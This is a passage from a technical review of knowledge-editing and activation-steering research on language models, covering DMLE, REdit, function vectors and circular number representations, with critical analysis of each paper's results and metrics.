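If the formula and description of the geometric mean have the same key $k$, one matrix cannot return a different value for each. A joint fit that minimises $\lVert x - v_f\rVert^2 + \lVert x - v_d\rVert^2$ returns the average of the two target values, $x = (v_f + v_d)/2$. The later layers then have to produce a formula or a sentence from this one vector, depending on the rest of the prompt. An instance prompt that mentions the numbers before the subject can have a somewhat different key, and its edit goes to other layers anyway.

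On Qwen2.5-7B, DMLE scored 96.5% on reliability, 63.5% on instance portability and 85.5% on rule understanding. Results were similar on GPT-J and Qwen2-7B. DMLE did much worse on Llama 3 8B, scoring 54.2% on reliability, 41.2% on portability and 45.9% on rule understanding. MEMIT's reliability on that model was also only 53.5%, so DMLE's low scores there may stem from MEMIT.

On average over the four models, DMLE scored 13.9 percentage points higher in portability and 50.2 points higher in rule understanding than the best existing method, which was the prompt in every case. But DMLE received all three forms of each rule, while the prompt contained only one. A prompt with the formula, the description and a worked example would be a fairer comparison, and it would need no change to the weights.

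DMLE also changed many answers outside the edit's scope. Its locality was between 47% and 52% on three models and 34% on Llama 3 8B. In one published example, the edited GPT-J still gave the correct area of a circle, but when prompted for the formula for the arithmetic mean of a and b, it wrote "The geometric mean of a and b is". That prompt shares most of its wording with the edited one, including the word "mean", from which the editor takes its key.

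### More forms or better layers?

Unlike the MEMIT baseline, DMLE edits every form of the rule and chooses different layers for different forms. In an ablation on two of the models, Wang and colleagues changed parts of the method separately and compared the results. The table also includes MEMIT's scores from the main experiment.

| Edit | Rule understanding, Qwen2-7B | Portability, Qwen2-7B | Rule understanding, Llama 3 8B | Portability, Llama 3 8B |
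|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 19.63 | 39.92 | 12.38 | 26.58 |
| All forms in the usual layers, separate updates | 82.50 | 50.58 | 42.25 | 35.50 |
| All forms in the usual layers, one joint update | 84.25 | 51.42 | 43.00 | 37.25 |
| Early and middle layers, separate updates | 84.88 | 63.92 | 44.25 | 40.42 |
| DMLE | 87.63 | 64.58 | 45.88 | 41.21 |

Nearly all of DMLE's improvement over MEMIT in rule understanding comes from editing all three forms. Doing so in the usual layers accounts for 63 of the 68 points gained on Qwen2-7B and 30 of the 33.5 gained on Llama 3 8B. The choice of layers adds only about 2 points on either model.

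This improvement may involve little transfer between forms. In the published geometric-mean example, the prompt that tests rule understanding is identical to the description prompt that DMLE edited, so for that rule the test measures DMLE's reliability. MEMIT seems to have been tested differently. Its reliability on Qwen2-7B was 98%, so if a third of its edits had been tested on the same prompts used to make them, its average for rule understanding would have been above 30%, but it was below 20%. MEMIT's score therefore appears to reflect transfer to forms it had not edited, whereas DMLE had edited all of them.

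The portability results better support the choice of layers. On Qwen2-7B, editing all forms in the usual layers raised portability by 10.7 points, and moving the edits to the early and middle layers raised it by another 13.3. On Llama 3 8B, the corresponding gains were 8.9 and 4.9 points. Sharing the update between formula and description added less than a point on each model.

This does not prove that instances belong in the middle layers. When all three edits go into the same layers and use similar keys, they have to share the same part of each matrix. Moving the instance edit elsewhere would reduce that conflict even if its new location had no special role. A researcher could test this by putting instances in the early layers and the other forms in the middle. Location would matter if portability fell back to about 50%, whereas separation would be enough if it stayed near 64%. Even for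 facts, causal tracing does not always identify the best layers to edit.

### Are the test numbers new?

Since DMLE edits a worked instance, portability means little unless the tests use other numbers. The published example changes the numbers but not the answer. The edit used 16 and 9, and the test asks for the geometric mean of 12 and 13. Both pairs add up to 25, so the correct answer is 5 in both cases, and a model that had only learned to write 5 after "geometric mean" would pass.

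GPT-J's full response, "G = sqrt(12 + 13) = sqrt(25) = 5", is somewhat more convincing. The model put the new numbers in the right places and wrote the intermediate result 25, which does not appear in the edited text. Still, the final 5 could come from memory. The numbers 20 and 16 would make a better test, because the new rule gives 6 and the old one gives about 17.9.

A second example concerns refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one material to another. The true law is $n_1\sin\theta_1 = n_2\sin\theta_2$, where $n$ describes the material and $\theta$ is the angle of the light. The edit replaces each product with a difference, $n_1 - \sin\theta_1 = n_2 - \sin\theta_2$, which makes it a false physical law of the kind that a researcher could also teach by fine-tuning. With $n_1 = 1.5$, $\sin\theta_1 = 0.5$ and $n_2 = 1.2$, the false law gives

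$\sin\theta_2 = 1.2 - (1.5 - 0.5) = 0.2$

whereas the true law gives 0.625. The edited GPT-J answered 0.2. But when the researchers asked "What is the mathematical formula for the law of refraction?", it wrote an unrelated equation. The three forms had not merged into one rule that the model could use however the question arose.

Even a correct answer on new numbers would not show that the edit had changed how the model calculates. The geometric-mean test has the model substitute the numbers into the formula. Once the model has written "sqrt(12 + 13)", it can finish with the addition and square roots it already knew. The edit changed the formula the model recalls and left its arithmetic unchanged. Before the edit, GPT-J answered the same test with 12 × 13 = 156 and took no square root, so it was not applying the true rule reliably either. A stricter test would ask for the number alone, without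 letting the model write out the formula first. This would be closer to the case of 37 + 58, where the model has to select and carry out the procedure in a single step.

Zhou and colleagues' Rule-Transfer Editing is a stronger way to keep instances out of the edit. It does not change the language model's weights. One small network compresses each edited rule into a set of vectors, and another combines the vectors relevant to a question and supplies the result to every attention layer of the language model. During training, the two networks learn to answer questions about instances of the training rules. For a test rule, they receive only the rule and must apply it to instances they have not seen. On a mixture of the three domains, the method improved the portability of edits to Llama 2 7B by 28.1% over the best existing methods.

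The legal example requires little calculation, since the model only has to check whether 0.56 lies between 0.20 and 0.80. The same design would be a demanding test if the rules were formulas. The researcher would train the networks on some of the 200 rules together with worked examples, then give them only the formula for each remaining rule and ask for numerical answers.

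## Editing patterns of logical inference

A rule of inference has placeholders, as a formula does, but they stand for statements instead of numbers. Modus tollens, for example, is the rule that "if A then B" and "not B" together imply "not A", whatever A and B are. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, asked whether editing one inference could correct every inference of the same form without disturbing the rest. They call this reasoning editing. Their edits correct mistakes, so the new answer is always logically right, whereas the formula edits in RuleEdit-200 replaced true rules with false ones.

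### Patterns and their instances

Lei and colleagues define a reasoning pattern as a set of premises and a goal, written with placeholders and logical connectives such as "not", "or" and "if". Replacing each placeholder with a statement gives an instance. The model must answer True if the premises imply the goal, False if they rule it out, and N/A if they do neither. Two patterns can look very similar:

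| Pattern | Instance | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Modus tollens: if A then B; not B; is A true? | If the pump has power, its light is on. The light is off. Does the pump have power? | False |
| Denying the antecedent: if A then B; not A; is B true? | If the pump has power, its light is on. The pump has no power. Is the light on? | N/A |

Suppose a model answers N/A to both questions, and a researcher edits the first answer to False. The edit has generality if the model also answers False when the same pattern is about rain and wet streets. It has locality if the model still answers N/A to the second question.

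In formal terms, let $S_i$ be the instances of pattern $i$, and let $f_{i,s}$ be the model after an edit to one instance $s$. The generality of that edit is its accuracy on the other instances,

$\dfrac{1}{|S_i|-1}\displaystyle\sum_{x \in S_i \setminus \{s\}} \mathbb{1}[f_{i,s}(x) = y^*(x)]$

where $y^*(x)$ is the correct answer. Lei and colleagues average this over instances and patterns. Their formula for locality is the edited model's accuracy on all the other patterns, but their verbal definition counts only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. The published scores fit the verbal definition better, since locality reaches 94% in a model that started with 61% of its answers right.

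The questions come from ContextHub, a benchmark that phrases each logical template in 11 everyday domains and in an abstract form with random strings as variables. Each template has 60 questions. The three difficulty levels contain 360, 600 and 2,880 questions, which implies 6, 10 and 48 templates. In one Level 1 question, uplift or powerful erosion would have given an area steep mountains, but the area has none. The model must infer whether erosion shaped the land.

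Because validity depends only on form, every instance of a pattern has the same correct answer. An edit could therefore raise generality on modus tollens by making the model more likely to answer "False". If the model always answered "False", locality would fall sharply, because most other patterns need a different answer. But a small increase in that tendency might change only the answers the model was uncertain about, and so reduce locality only slightly. A researcher could detect this by checking whether accuracy also rises on other patterns whose answer is "False". The locality score would miss such a rise because it excludes questions the model got wrong before the edit.

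### Stronger edits spread further

Lei and colleagues began with the simplest edit, fine-tuning the model on a single instance, and tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0002. Higher learning rates made the edit generalize to more instances of the same pattern but also spoiled more answers on other patterns.

If researchers could adjust only the learning rate, each gain in generality would reduce locality. Lei and colleagues therefore looked for a property of the model that determines how far an edit spreads.

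### The Circuit-Interference Law

They suspected that editing one pattern affects another when the model uses the same components for both. They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, in four steps.

1. They found a circuit for each pattern by scoring the model's edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. They averaged the scores over ten instances and kept the top 5% of edges.
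2. They measured the distance between the circuits of every two patterns.
3. They fine-tuned the model on a few instances of one pattern, $i$, and recorded how much its accuracy on each other pattern, $j$, changed.
4. They fitted a straight line to the relation between distance and change.

The scores in the first step come from edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Patching every edge separately would take a run of the model for each. The approximation uses gradients to estimate all the effects together. For an edge $e$ with activation $v_e$, the score is

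$w(e) = -\left\langle \nabla_{v_e} \log P(y^*),\; v_e^{\text{corrupted}} - v_e^{\text{clean}} \right\rangle$

The gradient measures how a small change in the activation affects the log-probability of the correct answer, and the second term is how much the activation changes when the prompt is corrupted. If the gradient is 0.2 and the activation falls by 3, the log-probability is estimated to fall by 0.6. The corrupted prompt keeps the premises, but its question is about a statement in them, so the model only has to recall it. High-scoring edges should therefore matter more for inference than for reading the premises.

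For the second step, Lei and colleagues used three distances. With $w_i$ and $w_j$ as the edge scores of the two patterns, the first two are

$d_{\text{Jaccard}} = 1 - \dfrac{\sum \min(w_i, w_j)}{\sum \max(w_i, w_j)}, \qquad d_{\text{edit}} = \dfrac{\sum |w_i - w_j|}{\sum \max(w_i, w_j)}$

The third, optimal transport, measures the least work needed to turn one arrangement of scores into the other. Shifting weight to a nearby edge takes less work than shifting it to a distant one.

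The first two measures are equivalent. The absolute difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller, so both formulas reduce to $(\sum\max - \sum\min)/\sum\max$, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For two circuits with scores (3, 1) and (1, 1), each gives 0.5. Their agreement therefore adds no evidence, and only optimal transport provides a separate check.

Interference is the absolute change in accuracy:

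$\Delta_{i \to j} = |\text{Acc}_j(\text{after editing } i) - \text{Acc}_j(\text{before})|$

The fitted line sloped downwards, which means patterns with more distant circuits interfered less. The correlation remained negative across different numbers of edited examples, random seeds and subsets of the data. Lei and colleagues call this the Circuit-Interference Law and describe interference as "proportional" to circuit overlap.

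That name is too strong for a negative correlation in one small model. A fitted line with an intercept does not establish proportionality, and elsewhere Lei and colleagues claim only that interference falls as distance grows. The data points are also not independent, because the 30 ordered pairs at Level 1 come from six patterns, each of which appears in ten pairs.

Interference is measured as the absolute change in accuracy, so an edit that raises accuracy on another pattern from 50% to 60% counts the same as one that lowers it to 40%. The correlation therefore supports the claim that edits have larger effects on patterns with similar circuits, but not that those effects are harmful. Shared answers may also contribute to the correlation. If the answer to two patterns is False, their edge scores are based on the probability of the same word, which could make their circuits look alike, and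 an edit that promotes that word would improve accuracy on both.

### Overlap in other models and tasks

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent test of the law in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 7B, on sentiment classification, question answering or translation, and used edge attribution patching to find the components behind each task. Across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, training on one task usually impaired the other, and the impairment tended to be greater when the two shared more components. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance, which is better evidence of a causal role than the correlation alone.

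For similar tasks, however, overlap usually accompanied improvement. In 23 of 24 comparisons, training on one dataset improved performance on the other dataset for the same task. But the amount of overlap between two circuits is a poor predictor of whether an edit will help or harm. In Qwen2-0.5B, training on one question-answering dataset raised performance on another by 57%, with an overlap of 40%. Training the same model on film-review sentiment lowered its performance on a translation dataset by 88%, although the overlap was almost the same, at 39%.

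A single distance also cannot represent effects that run in only one direction. According to *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026), amplifying 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 reduced the fluency of a model's poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points, but amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. A change in an early layer affects all later layers, but a change in a late layer cannot affect calculations in earlier ones. Lei and colleagues' distances are the same in both directions, so they would predict equal interference.

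These circuits may not even be specific to individual tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition and Boolean logic, in five models. When the circuits were made up of attention heads and whole MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while circuits found for the same task by two different attribution methods overlapped by only 0.23. Lei and colleagues varied the distance measure but not the attribution method, which may matter more.

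Addition was a partial exception. When components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit were removed, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. An editor may therefore be more likely to isolate addition than an inference, at least from tasks as different as those in this comparison.

A single pattern may also involve several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and found a separate circuit for each variant. Each circuit still accounted for the model's behaviour on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. They also showed that averaging scores over mixed examples can combine distinct mechanisms into one apparently successful circuit. ContextHub's instances of modus tollens range over 11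 domains, so the average over ten instances could hide such differences. An edit to an instance about medicine might then have no effect on one about geography, even though the logic is identical.

### How REdit reshapes circuits

If overlap between circuits spreads an edit to the wrong patterns, changing the circuits before editing should help. Lei and colleagues' method, REdit, first trains the model to use similar circuits for instances of the same pattern and different circuits for different patterns. It then makes the edit.

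The training works on the edge scores. For each pattern, REdit computes the scores for two separate groups of instances and scales each list of scores to length 1. Let $\tilde w_i$ be one list, $\tilde w_{i^+}$ the other list for the same pattern, and $\tilde w_j$ the lists for other patterns. The loss for $i$ is

$L_i = -\log \dfrac{\exp(\tilde w_i \cdot \tilde w_{i^+})}{\exp(\tilde w_i \cdot \tilde w_{i^+}) + \sum_j \exp(\tilde w_i \cdot \tilde w_j)}$

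The products measure similarity, so the loss falls when the two lists for the same pattern become more alike or the lists for different patterns become less alike. For example, if the similarity is 0.9 within the pattern and 0.5 with one other pattern, the loss is about 0.51. Reducing the second similarity to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.37.

Training on a limited set of patterns might separate only those patterns. To extend the effect to other patterns, REdit uses a form of meta-learning. It makes temporary copies of the model, trains each for five steps on a different comparison, and moves the original weights towards the average of the copies' weights. This favours changes that several comparisons share.

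REdit limits the damage from editing in two ways. It penalises changes in the model's answer probabilities on questions that the model already gets right. It also adjusts the gradient, the direction in which training would move the weights, by removing half of the component that would alter the model's performance on the current pattern. REdit applies this projection to each training step, whereas AlphaEdit projects a finished weight update.

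After reshaping, the edit itself is ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on one instance for ten steps.

### Results on logic, dates and word problems

Lei and colleagues compared REdit with plain LoRA, ROME, AlphaEdit and BIMT, a training method that encourages a network to form separate modules. They adapted BIMT to language models, then applied the same LoRA edit. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's percentage scores on the easiest and hardest levels. For the unedited model, the generality column shows ordinary accuracy.

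| Method | Generality, Level 1 | Locality, Level 1 | Generality, Level 3 | Locality, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 60.7 | – | 45.1 | – |
| LoRA | 63.8 | 84.9 | 50.1 | 92.3 |
| ROME | 67.8 | 89.8 | 51.5 | 94.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 92.2 |
| BIMT, then LoRA | 72.2 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| REdit | 74.1 | 94.3 | 55.0 | 94.4 |

The generality scores look high because the model already answered many of the questions correctly. At Level 1, the LoRA edit improved accuracy on other instances of the pattern by only 3.1 percentage points, and REdit improved it by 13.4. At Level 3, REdit led AlphaEdit by 0.8 points, less than the variation between runs, and ROME had slightly better locality.

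Some of REdit's 13.4-point gain comes from reshaping the model before the edit. Lei and colleagues found that reshaping alone raised accuracy modestly at every level, and most at Level 1. They suggest that reshaping may suppress faulty circuits. A fair measure of the edit's effect therefore starts from the reshaped model's accuracy, which is higher than 60.7%.

The ablations suggest that the protections matter more for locality on easy questions and more for generality on hard ones. Without the gradient projection, locality at Level 1 fell from 94.3% to 89.5%, while generality hardly changed. At Level 3, generality fell from 55.0% to 50.9%, almost as low as with plain LoRA. Removing the meta-learning had a smaller effect, about one point of generality at either level.

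Lei and colleagues also reshaped the model on 20% to 80% of the patterns and edited the remaining ones. Generality and locality were still better than without reshaping. This matters in practice because researchers won't know in advance every inference they will need to correct. Level 1 has only six patterns, however, so 20% of them is one or two.

On Gemma 3 1B, REdit again had the highest generality at Levels 1 and 3, although at Level 1 it beat AlphaEdit by only 1.4 points. On questions about dates, such as one asking for the day after Christmas Eve in a given year, REdit raised Qwen's accuracy on other instances from 41.5% to 57.6%, compared with 44.2% for LoRA and 49.5% for ROME.

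For mathematics, the researchers used 600 word problems from TemplateGSM, a collection made by filling templates with different names, objects and numbers. In one problem, a woman sells 238 air fryers in April and 119 in May, and the model must give the total, 357, without showing its working. Other instances of this template have different totals, so an edit cannot succeed just by making one answer more likely, as it could in the logic tests. REdit scored higher than the other methods, but every method did worse than it had on logic, and ROME and AlphaEdit produced little generality.

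This is the closest that reasoning editing has come to changing the answer to 37 + 58. But, as with the edited formulas, the model may score better without calculating differently. It may only have learned that this kind of story calls for addition. Testing the model on the bare sum "238 + 119 =" before and after the edit would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Can an edit to middle layers reach an inference?

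Lei and colleagues argue that ROME does poorly because it changes only the middle MLP layers, while the components for reasoning are spread more widely. Their scores do not fit this explanation well. ROME had higher generality than plain LoRA at all three levels, by 4.0, 2.9 and 1.4 points, and higher locality as well. The generality differences at Levels 1 and 3 are within the variation between runs, but they give no sign that edits to the middle layers generalize less well than LoRA edits.

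Other results support their view. ROME succeeded much less often than the other methods on the edited question itself. On Gemma 3 1B, its generality was lower than LoRA's at Level 1 (57.3% against 64.8%) and Level 3 (59.5% against 62.0%), but slightly higher at Level 2.

ROME's low success rate may simply reflect how it was configured. ROME needs the last token of a subject, but a question about pumps and lights has no obvious subject, and the researchers do not specify which token they used. They also chose the learning rate for every method from the same narrow range, 0.00005 to 0.0002. ROME uses a learning rate only to search for a new value vector, and a rate suited to fine-tuning may be far too low for that search. If the search changed the vector too little, edits would fail but also leave other outputs mostly unchanged, which matches ROME's low success and high locality. Until someone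 tests ROME at several tokens, layers and learning rates, these results cannot show that it is unable to edit inference patterns.

### The price of reshaping the model first

Reshaping a 3-billion-parameter model takes 200 rounds of about a minute each on four A100 processors, or roughly 13 processor-hours. It also requires a labelled collection of many reasoning patterns. This effort is hard to justify for a single correction, but easier to justify if the reshaped model is used for many later edits. Lei and colleagues tested edits to one instance at a time, so it is not clear how well the patterns stay separate after a long series of edits.

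Anyone repeating the work will need the published code, because the written description is inconsistent. The stated rate for moving the original weights towards the trained copies is one millionth. At that rate, 200 rounds would cover only 0.02% of the distance a copy typically moves, which could hardly produce the reported gains. The printed algorithm also projects a gradient against itself, which would only halve each step, whereas the main text describes projecting it against a separate gradient.

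Reshaping is a round of training before anyone has chosen what to edit, and it changes the model's accuracy by itself. It is therefore not a knowledge edit in the usual sense, though the final LoRA step is. REdit is better described as preparation that makes a model easier to edit.

Reshaping the model before the edit could damage abilities that none of the tests cover. BIMT's low locality suggests that the scores compare the final model with the original one, in which case REdit's 94% reflects any harm that reshaping did to the model's answers to the logic questions. But the locality tests cover only the same kind of task as the edit. Lei and colleagues did not test whether the reshaped model still recalls facts, writes fluently or adds as well as before.

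Fully separate circuits also have a drawback. Modus tollens and denying the antecedent both require the model to process "if" and "not", and a model that handles these words with shared components can apply what it learns about one pattern to the other. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may help models generalise. After reshaping, correcting how the model handles "not" in one pattern might no longer correct it in the others. Locality would improve, but a researcher who wanted to fix negation everywhere would need a separate edit for each pattern.

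Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, avoid this by identifying the circuit relevant to an edit and adapting it, without first reorganising the model more generally. They designed the method for edited facts that a model has to use in several steps of reasoning, not for rules of inference.

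## Steering activations to change an operation

An editor can also leave the weights alone and change a model's activations while it runs. Additive steering does this by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer and token:

$h' = h + \alpha v$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Researchers usually compute $v$ by recording activations on examples with some property, such as past-tense sentences, and taking either their mean or the difference between that mean and the mean for contrasting examples.

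A function vector is a steering vector built from examples of a task. Todd and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2024, gave models prompts with worked examples such as "go: went" and identified the attention heads that contributed most to the right answer. They added up those heads' average outputs at the last token. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

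*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with fine-tuning and prompting as ways to adapt a model. A clear advantage of steering is that a user can undo it completely by no longer adding the vector. The paper's literature review finds that vectors built from differences between averages have good reliability and little effect on unrelated behaviour. It finds mixed evidence that the changes generalise, which is the most important requirement for an edit to a computation.

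### Selecting an operation, changing a value, creating an operation

Suppose a steering vector changes a model's answer to 37 + 58. If the new answer is −21, the vector has probably switched the model to subtraction, an operation it already had. If the new answer is 96, there are at least two explanations. The model may be treating 58 as 59 and adding as usual, in which case the vector has changed an operand. Or the model may now add one to every sum, which is a different operation.

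Further prompts can distinguish the two explanations for 96. If the model treats 58 as 59, the change should affect every operation that uses 58, so 58 × 2 should become 118. If the model instead adds one to every sum, 58 × 2 can remain 116. Even then, the operation may not be wholly new, since the model could be combining ordinary addition with "plus one", both of which it already has.

### Choosing a tense

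Verb tense is a good test of selection because any fluent model can form the past, present and future. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered the tense and aspect of whole sentences in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Aspect marks whether an action is complete, ongoing or repeated, as in "she has driven" and "she is driving". They used labelled sentences to find a direction for each tense and aspect, then added it to the last token's activation each time the model generated a new token.

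When the prompt asked for any sentence, steering produced the chosen tense without breaking the sentence in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen. For aspect, the figures were 66% and 51%. The researchers also gave the models examples of repeating a sentence or rewriting it in another tense, so the prompt itself called for a particular form. Success then ranged from 73% for tense in Qwen to 18% for aspect in both models. These are the best results from a search over layers and steering strengths, and a user who guessed the settings would probably do worse.

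The output mostly stayed fluent. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, rose only a little in most settings. But steering often changed the content of the sentence. Llama's unsteered output to one prompt was "The sun is shining brightly in the sky." With the future-tense vector, it produced "I'm going to the store to buy some milk." In a repetition task, steering towards the past turned "He has thought about this" into "He had not thought about anything else", which is in the right tense but means something different.

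The side effects depended on where and how long the researchers steered. In one repetition example, adding the past-tense vector just before the verb turned "It is snowing" into "It was snowing". Adding it at every generated token gave "It was a day", and adding it at the end of the sentence in the prompt did nothing. The steering strength $\alpha$ had to be between 5 and 25 for Llama and between 100 and 250 for Qwen, probably because Qwen's activations are larger.

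### Editing a state that the model has written down

Showing that steering changed a value requires evidence that the model goes on to use the new value, not just that its answer changed. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task to test this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. The model starts in a known state, reads a sequence of moves and works out the final state. Each state has two visible bits and one hidden bit. A move always flips one visible bit, but its effect on the hidden bit depends on the moves before it, so the model has to keep track of the order. They used two sets of rules, taken from the mathematical groups $Q_8$ and $D_8$.

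They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move. They then changed the activation at the token where the model had written the current hidden bit, without changing the written token. Let $s$ be the current state, $\tilde s$ the same state with the hidden bit flipped, and $\mu$ the average activation in a given state. The edit is

$h' = h + \Pi\,(\mu_{\tilde s} - \mu_s)$

where $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen 16-dimensional subspace, which the researchers call a register. If the model computes from the register, its next hidden bit should be the one that follows from applying the next move to $\tilde s$. The table shows how often that happened, on cases where the edited and original states lead to different bits.

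| Condition | $Q_8$ | $D_8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with the earlier states supplied | 80% | 91% |
| Qwen, same-size subspace chosen at random | about 2% | about 2% |
| Qwen, with states it generated itself | 66% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B, with the earlier states supplied | 93% | 94% |

Two further tests show that the edit does not simply push the model towards one answer. When Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move, the predicted bit usually changed too. They also copied the register from another sequence in which the same state had led to the opposite bit. Qwen followed the current move in 80% of cases for $Q_8$ and 90% for $D_8$, and repeated the other sequence's bit in the rest.

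The original model and a version trained only on final answers did no better than chance after the same edit. The register therefore became usable only after the model learned to write its states down. The register is also small, since one direction was enough to flip the bit in $Q_8$ and two in $D_8$.

Editing a state that the model has already written down resembles changing how the model reads its own text, so it does not show that an editor could change a value that never appears there, such as the carry in 37 + 58. The closest evidence for unwritten arithmetic comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark, who inserted a different number's helix at an operand's token in GPT-J. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and inserted the remaining 20%, the method still worked better than a standard statistical summary. However, the numbers were in the prompt, so this edit also changed something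 that the model reads.

### Function vectors take another route

For comparison, Shih, Winnicki and Darve built a function vector for the $Q_8$ task. It produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the register edit. The vector was about twice as large as the register edit and pointed in a mostly different direction. Only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay inside the register, so it was not just another way of writing the same value there.

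They then examined function vectors on two tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained ten examples with their answers shuffled, so that "dog" might appear with the Spanish for "cat", and was paired with a matching prompt that had the correct answers. The researchers tested whether different interventions could make the model prefer the right answer as strongly with the shuffled prompt as with the correct one.

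As a reference, they copied the last token's activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. This made both models prefer the right answer in all 64 test cases. The table gives the other effects as percentages of this reference effect. A negative figure means the intervention favoured a wrong answer.

| Intervention at a single layer | Qwen, present to past | Llama, English to Spanish |
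|---|---|---|
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Function vector reduced to the natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Another task's function vector, same size as the first | 66.5 | −2.8 |
| Random direction, same size | 17.5 | −31.6 |

The natural size is the typical distance between the activations for the shuffled and correct prompts. At its usual strength, the function vector was 77 times that size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, so it did not work by recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer.

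This is less surprising given that the attention heads that supplied the vectors all lie in later layers than the ones where the researchers added them (layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama). The correct prompt's activation at those early layers could not yet contain the heads' output. Copying a single activation from a layer just above the heads might have a much larger effect. Shih and colleagues limit their conclusion to the layer and token they tested, and to one selected task per model.

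In Qwen, a vector of the same size made for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, so a high success rate there is little evidence of what the vector represents. In Llama, only the correct vector helped. Even so, the effect in both models seems tied to particular words. When the prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and the researchers swapped the labels, the unsteered models usually followed the swap, but the steering effect did not.

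### Why one vector cannot add one

In the register experiment, the researchers chose the vector based on the current state, which they knew. They moved the activation in one direction to turn a 0 into a 1 and in the opposite direction to turn a 1 into a 0. A fixed vector can set the bit to a chosen value, but it cannot flip whatever value is there. Adding one to a digit raises the same problem, because the required change depends on the digit.

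The circular number codes that researchers have found in several models make this easy to work out. In an idealised version, the digit $n$ lies at

$(\cos 36n^\circ,\ \sin 36n^\circ)$

so that the ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle and 9 is next to 0. Adding one is then a rotation by 36°. The digit 0 has to move from (1, 0) to (0.81, 0.59), a displacement of (−0.19, 0.59). The digit 5 has to move from (−1, 0) to (−0.81, −0.59), a displacement of (0.19, −0.59), which is exactly the opposite. Over all ten digits the displacements average to zero, so in terms of average squared error, no fixed vector is better than adding nothing.

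The next table shows the result if the editor adds (−0.19, 0.59) to every digit anyway and later layers read the nearest digit in angle.

| Original digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Digit after adding the vector | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

Three digits move to the correct place, four stay where they were and three go down by one. Increasing the vector's strength doesn't help. At six times the strength, the vector outweighs the original position and every digit becomes 3, the digit that lies in the vector's direction.

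A linear map solves the problem, because the change it makes depends on the activation it receives. Multiplying by

$\begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & -0.59 \\ 0.59 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}$

rotates every digit by 36°, and the editor doesn't need to know which digit is present. In a real model, the map would apply only to the two directions that contain the circle and leave the rest of the activation alone.

GPT-J represents numbers as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles. Adding the same vector to every number could produce the right change along the line, but not around the circles. Later layers may also do something more complicated with the result than match it to the nearest angle.

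Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested steering on the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, they gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and replaced an activation in a late layer with points on a path from one day to another. The model's answer passed through the days in order when the path followed a curve fitted through all seven. When the path was a straight line, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any single day. Gradually increasing the strength of one steering vector also moves the activation along a straight line.

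Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the days of the week behave like seven separate states in the same model. When they steered at layer 2, small movements near a day had little effect, but the output changed quickly in the gaps between days. Moving part of the way to the next day also did not make the model predict a later time of day. To change the output to the next day, an edit therefore has to move the activation into the region around that day.

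The angles between neighbouring days ranged from 44° to 60°, while even spacing would be 51°. Rotating by a seventh of a turn would therefore miss the next day by at most about 8°. Since the model is least sensitive near each day, an error of that size might do little harm. The larger doubt is whether the model uses the circle to calculate. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that a model can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle without computing with it. If that is true here, rotating the circle would leave the answer unchanged.

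### Reflections and conceptors

The best measured example of a map that depends on the activation comes from subject-verb agreement. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, trained simple classifiers on BERT's activations to find the directions that separate singular from plural subjects. For one such direction $b$ of length 1, their intervention is

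$h' = h - \beta\,(h \cdot b)\,b$

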